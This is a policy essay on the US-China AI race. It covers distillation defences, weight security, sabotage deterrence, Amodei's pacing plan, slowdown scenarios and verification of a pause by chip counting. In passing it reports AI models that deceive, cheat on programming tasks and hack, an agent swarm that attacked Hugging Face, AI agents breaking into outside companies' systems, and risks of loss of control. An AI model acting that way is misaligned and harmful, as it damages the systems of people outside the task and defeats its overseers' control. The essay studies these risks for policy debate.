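Anthropic now tries to trace fraudulent accounts to the organization behind them, makes some users prove their identity, and uses classifiers (programs that recognize suspicious requests) to block copying. Since Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The three agencies recommend that companies share intelligence and give suspected copiers subtly altered answers. Altered answers could harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

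These defences have had some success. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to others. The September campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at finding them. Chinese companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude. This is harder to stop, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). One company's defences mostly send copiers elsewhere, so American companies would have to protect their models together.

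The surest defence against distillation is to keep a model private, though the developer then gives up sales. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use.

### Protecting the weights

Distillation produces an imperfect copy. A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, gets the model itself.

One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 18 days to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, which gives guards time to notice. A company can also give fewer employees access to the weights and keep fewer copies. These measures slow research, so a company in a close race has a reason to skimp on them.

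The US government has done less about weights than about chips. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration chose not to enforce the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026, leaving the security of weights largely to the companies.

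Better security for model weights is probably the least provocative way to hold a rival back, since it takes away nothing the rival has a right to. It also keeps dangerous models from criminals. But *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a rival unable to steal the winning model may see an attack as its only chance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. A threatened power could spy on the rival's project, hack it to disrupt the training of new models and, as a last resort, attack its data centres. If both sides expect this, neither gains by racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,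 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that governments make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and building data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a decisive training run may look like any other, and a breakthrough in methods might not be visible from outside. A government would have to strike first on the basis of an intelligence estimate, which can be badly wrong, as when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force during the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

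Sabotage might also fail. A large project can keep copies of its work and spread its computing over many sites, so an attack might delay it by only a few weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the dash, a 50 per cent chance of daring to act and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. The overall chance of successful sabotage is then only 15 per cent, which would hardly deter a country that expected to dominate the world.

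Responding to this problem by threatening heavier attacks would increase the danger of war. Given Rendall and colleagues' doubts about such attacks, the other side might not believe the threat until an intelligence explosion was visibly under way, when leaders would have very little time to decide. The threat also applies to whoever is ahead, so for now it would hold back the United States more than China.

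### Whether controls buy time or provoke the rival

There is good evidence that chip controls slow China. DeepSeek has repeatedly called its shortage of computing power its biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Such people want more chips, so they have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they would also have a reason to play it down to reassure investors. There may already be signs that the November rule is working. Several Chinese developers are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more, according to ABC News reporting cited in the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026).

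Nvidia's chief, Huang, has argued the opposite. In September 2025 he warned that American restrictions, combined with Beijing's policies, would help China's chip industry, which he said was only "nanoseconds behind us", according to Malay Mail's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Nvidia makes money by selling to China, and its own published plans contradict his claim about the gap. McGuire found that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei has since said that its next chip will be ready three quarters early, but producing millions of them will be harder than making the first.

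Some American officials hoped that selling China older chips would slow its push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. That hasn't happened so far. After Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing still steered companies towards Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 per cent in 2026, to $12 billion. China had begun its main chip programmes before the 2022 controls made them more urgent. Lifting the controls now wouldn't make American suppliers look reliable again.

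Chip controls therefore slow China now but could help it later. They are worthwhile if transformative AI arrives before about 2030, while Chinese chip factories are still far behind. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create the industry that lets China catch up. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory reduce that risk. Banning chip sales gives Huawei a protected market, but also banning equipment sales limits how much Huawei can sell there.

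The evidence is weaker that controls have convinced Beijing it is in a race to superintelligence. In 2022 Chinese officials accused Washington of trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", and they have threatened countermeasures over the distillation charges. But as Beijing's limits on buying H200s suggest, four years of controls have caused resentment and a rush to make chips, with no clear sign that the state is rushing to build superintelligence. Beijing might respond differently if it thought the United States was months from winning.

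Even a successful control makes nobody safer if American companies use the extra time, and any cheap computing power they gain in Malaysia, to race one another.

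## Slowing down, alone or by agreement with the rival

A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking for the means to slow down, which thezvi discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September Amodei published his own plan for pacing AI development.

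### Amodei's three steps

An open letter asked for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about AI's dangers by studying them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, which gives researchers something to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

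His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

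Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Its evaluators were to get desks, badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Without people inside, nobody could tell whether a company had kept its promise to slow down. thezvi finds that in practice the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect.

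Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank. The policy writer Aditya Sinha adds in The New Indian Express that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas an AI company invites its own evaluators and can redact what they write. Both are right about the limits of the first step, because evaluators can embarrass a company but can't stop a training run.

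The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, but Sinha notes that none of them named a rate of progress, so they gave up nothing by endorsing it.

By November Amodei was asking for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would pace frontier development. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model.

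### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic took two further steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

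The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low, but even a week would be small compared with the six-week delay.

The delay achieves so little because Anthropic's research continues. Pretraining is now a small part of the work. Qian cites an estimate that its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share used for later stages of training would rise from 5 to 55 per cent. During the delay, researchers can keep improving existing models, use them in research, and test ideas for the next model on a small scale. When the large pretraining run starts in January, it can use better methods than Anthropic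 had in November. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues, but says it will make up only part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The 14-day wait should do more, because it slows the research itself. Anthropic would start using each new model for research two weeks late, which would delay every model built afterwards. Lifland expects that keeping the rule throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming the law began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

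Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, rather than to postpone dangerous AI. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow, and that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If that work prevents the theft of one frontier model, it will help the American lead far more than the delay hurts it.

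Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because the company's October filing to go public mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway.

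The 14-day rule is also hard to check because it exempts safety research. A study of why a model cheats on programming tasks might well make the next model better at programming, and Anthropic decides whether such a study counts as safety research.

### Whether China would overtake

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that China's speed depends partly on America's. It therefore found it too simple to assume, as many people do, that if the United States slowed down, China would continue at its present speed and eventually pass it. The article examined two kinds of slowdown.

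In the first, the United States limits what companies can put into research, such as compute or automated researchers. If American companies gave up half the compute they use for AI development, their compute advantage over China would fall from 16 times to 8 times. At the earlier rate of 3.25 months per doubling, the lead that comes from compute would shrink from 13 months to 9.75.

How much lead would remain depends on how the follower keeps up with the leader. The Institute for Progress thinks China saves 6.5 months through distillation, which could be a fixed amount or half of whatever the lead would otherwise be.

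| Compute American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead if following always saves 6.5 months | Actual lead if following always halves the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

On either assumption, America could halve its compute and stay ahead, but giving up three-quarters would risk losing the lead. The lead would shrink gradually, since American companies would keep the models they already had. They would also still own the idle chips and could start using them again if China came close to catching up.

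The weak point in this calculation is the rate of 3.25 months. At the top of Scott Alexander's range, each halving of compute shortens the lead by 7.2 months, which could use up all of it. Ordinary safety measures would shorten the lead only slightly on any of these figures, and Astral Codex Ten argues that their effect on the race is too small to matter. If safety work took 5 per cent of American compute, the lead would shrink by about a week at the institute's rate.

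In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models, which leaves Chinese companies less to copy. Suppose American companies held every model for an extra six months. If China kept its present pace, its lag behind released models would shrink from seven months to one, but it would still be nine months behind the unreleased ones. If having less to copy slowed China by six months, it would be seven months behind released models and fifteen months behind unreleased ones.

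Delaying the release of models would cost American companies revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. A more serious drawback is that the companies could still use the models in their own research, so delays do little to prevent a loss of control inside a laboratory. Limits on research address that danger directly but, unlike release delays, reduce the American lead.

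China may soon gain less from following the United States. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But when a model writes software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own computer, where a copier can still record every action. If the defences hold up, China's lag could grow towards 13 or 14 months, and the United States would have more room to slow down.

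### How slowing down could go wrong

The follower might respond by speeding up. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a leader that pauses can face a follower that races, and Sinha thinks Amodei's plan would create this situation. Suppose the United States has a lead worth nine months of ordinary progress and halves its pace.

- If China keeps its present pace, it gains half a month every month and catches up in 18 months.
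- If China speeds up by half, it catches up in nine months.
- If China has less to copy and slows to three-quarters of its present pace, it needs three years.

ChinaTalk's argument supports the slowest of these outcomes. Beijing's push to match Mythos is a reason to fear the fastest, although China would find it hard to go 50 per cent faster for long without more chips. China would also have to invent more for itself as it drew level, because it would have less of the leader's work to follow.

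The United States could slow down without knowing which of these will happen. It could test each new Chinese model and return to full speed if the gap fell below an agreed number of months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can start on the day of release. These tests wouldn't detect a secret project, so a government that relied on this rule would also need good intelligence about where China's chips were going.

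President Trump's refusal is a more immediate obstacle. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". Sinha reports that Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Without a law, only the companies that volunteer would slow down, and if other American companies took their place, dangerous AI would arrive at nearly the same time.

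A slowdown by America alone may also be too short. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but in a passage StanislavKrym quotes, he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China keeps its pace, America can't gain more time than its lead. Preventing China from following might raise that limit to 13 or 14 months, just over the minimum Amodei wants.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build AI first. That is a strong objection to a permanent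 pause by America alone, but a weak one to Lifland's plan, which ends the pause if China won't join. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

The last problem is political. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a longer lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which leaves open when to start using it to slow down. According to The Indian Express, he also argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could create more room for negotiation. That is far too slow if a catastrophic swarm is possible within 6 to 12 months. A government that intends to use its lead for safety should say now how many months of it they would give up.

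The government could also tie the slowdown to danger instead of to the size of the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, so they prefer measures that would do little harm if the danger never comes. Their approach works only if the government has access to information inside the companies. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that outsiders might not learn in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

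### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*). Before another round of talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing frontier AI development.

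The known result is more modest. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, according to Amodei. A hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development, but it could prevent a war. American AI agents broke into outside companies' systems several times in 2026. If a swarm of agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened.

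In the United States, Amodei says, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That is some change for an administration whose president had dismissed the danger as a hoax. But advocacy alone doesn't oblige any company to admit evaluators, and Amodei still wants Congress to make this a requirement.

Beijing has criticized the pacing proposal. The foreign ministry responded with a charge of "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, said the plan was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation is partly propaganda, but it was easy to make because Amodei's essay has, by Sinha's count, three paragraphs on restricting chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.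 Chinese officials are being asked to slow down alongside a country that also wants to keep China as far behind as possible.

Chinese officials say they want international rules. Semafor's *View* notes that China's top diplomat has spoken of speeding up the creation of a global organization for AI cooperation. Joining a body that China helped found would be easier for Beijing than accepting an American company's plan.

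Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, starting with the easiest.

| Level | What both sides would promise | What each would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to let AI help anyone make biological weapons | How the other side's models answer dangerous requests |
| 2 | To test powerful models for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release | Whether the tests took place and were honest |
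| 3 | To keep recursive self-improvement below a speed limit | How quickly the other side's AI is improving its successors |
| 4 | To pause entirely | Whether anyone is developing stronger AI anywhere |

Neither side would give up much at the first two levels, since both would suffer from an epidemic or a runaway hacking agent. A ban on help with biological weapons would still be awkward for China, whose companies release open-weight models, because anyone who downloads such a model can train away its refusals. The companies might have to remove dangerous knowledge from their models or stop releasing the most capable ones. Amodei thinks the fourth level is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

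### What a rival can see from outside

Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests because, as Sinha explains, other countries could detect an atmospheric test from a distance but not an underground one. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the arms race continued, with both superpowers testing underground.

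In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced limits on missile launchers, which satellites could count without anyone entering the other country. The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites couldn't see. Both sides then fitted more warheads to their missiles.

Amodei uses SALT as the model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects that outsiders cannot measure the rate of improvement, because a data centre training the next model looks the same as one answering users' questions. METR's study of Anthropic shows that measuring it from inside is hard too. The study estimated the pace at 1.3 to 3 times the old one, a range too wide to show whether the company was keeping to a limit of twice the old pace. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's inspectors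 even as much access as METR had.

### Counting chips

Verification is more promising if the agreement limits something physical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of operations used to train a model. Members would track AI chips to check compliance. The coalition would also restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI.

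The number of chips sets a limit on how much training a country can do in a given time. Suppose the cap were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned American export rule on model weights. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in real training it might manage 40 per cent of that. The time needed is

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cheat with 30,000 hidden chips would take around 97 days to reach the cap. If inspectors knew where every large group of chips was, they would also know how quickly anyone could break the agreement.

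They would need a very complete inventory, since 30,000 chips is less than 5% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Chips that report their own location would help track new hardware but not the older chips already in China, and Beijing might suspect that American tracking devices had other functions too.

A cap on training also shares the weakness of SALT, because each side could try to get more from what the agreement allows. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what had taken nine times as many at the start. The cap would have to keep falling, or the agreement would have to slow the research that makes training more efficient. Research is much harder to police than chips, since a few people with a modest amount of computing may be enough to develop a useful idea.

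Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that lack adequate safeguards. Experts often disagree about whether safeguards are adequate, whereas inspectors could check compute use against a numerical limit. Counting chips wouldn't be enough, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. Inspectors would also need records from inside the data centre and a way to confirm that they were genuine.

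The technology for verifying a pause isn't ready. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of AI risk for the US government, says nobody can yet confidently confirm that China has stopped. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris also calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people. The Senate is less of a barrier than he suggests, since the 1972 missile limits needed only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and the lack of verification is the bigger problem. If the accident happened before the technology was ready, the two leaders would have to trust each other or give up on a deal. That is a good reason to pay for the technology now, as Fist and colleagues recommend.

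The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, would have the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor calls its measures against cheating "pretty far-out" and compares its view of world leaders to a fairy tale. The doubts about the leaders are reasonable, but verification would only have to catch cheating before it brought a decisive advantage. While people still do most AI research, a rival that trained in secret for three months might gain about three months of ordinary progress, and the other side could respond. If AI were making research 25 times faster, the same three months could bring six years of it. Any inspection system will therefore work better if the two governments set it up before AI takes over the research.
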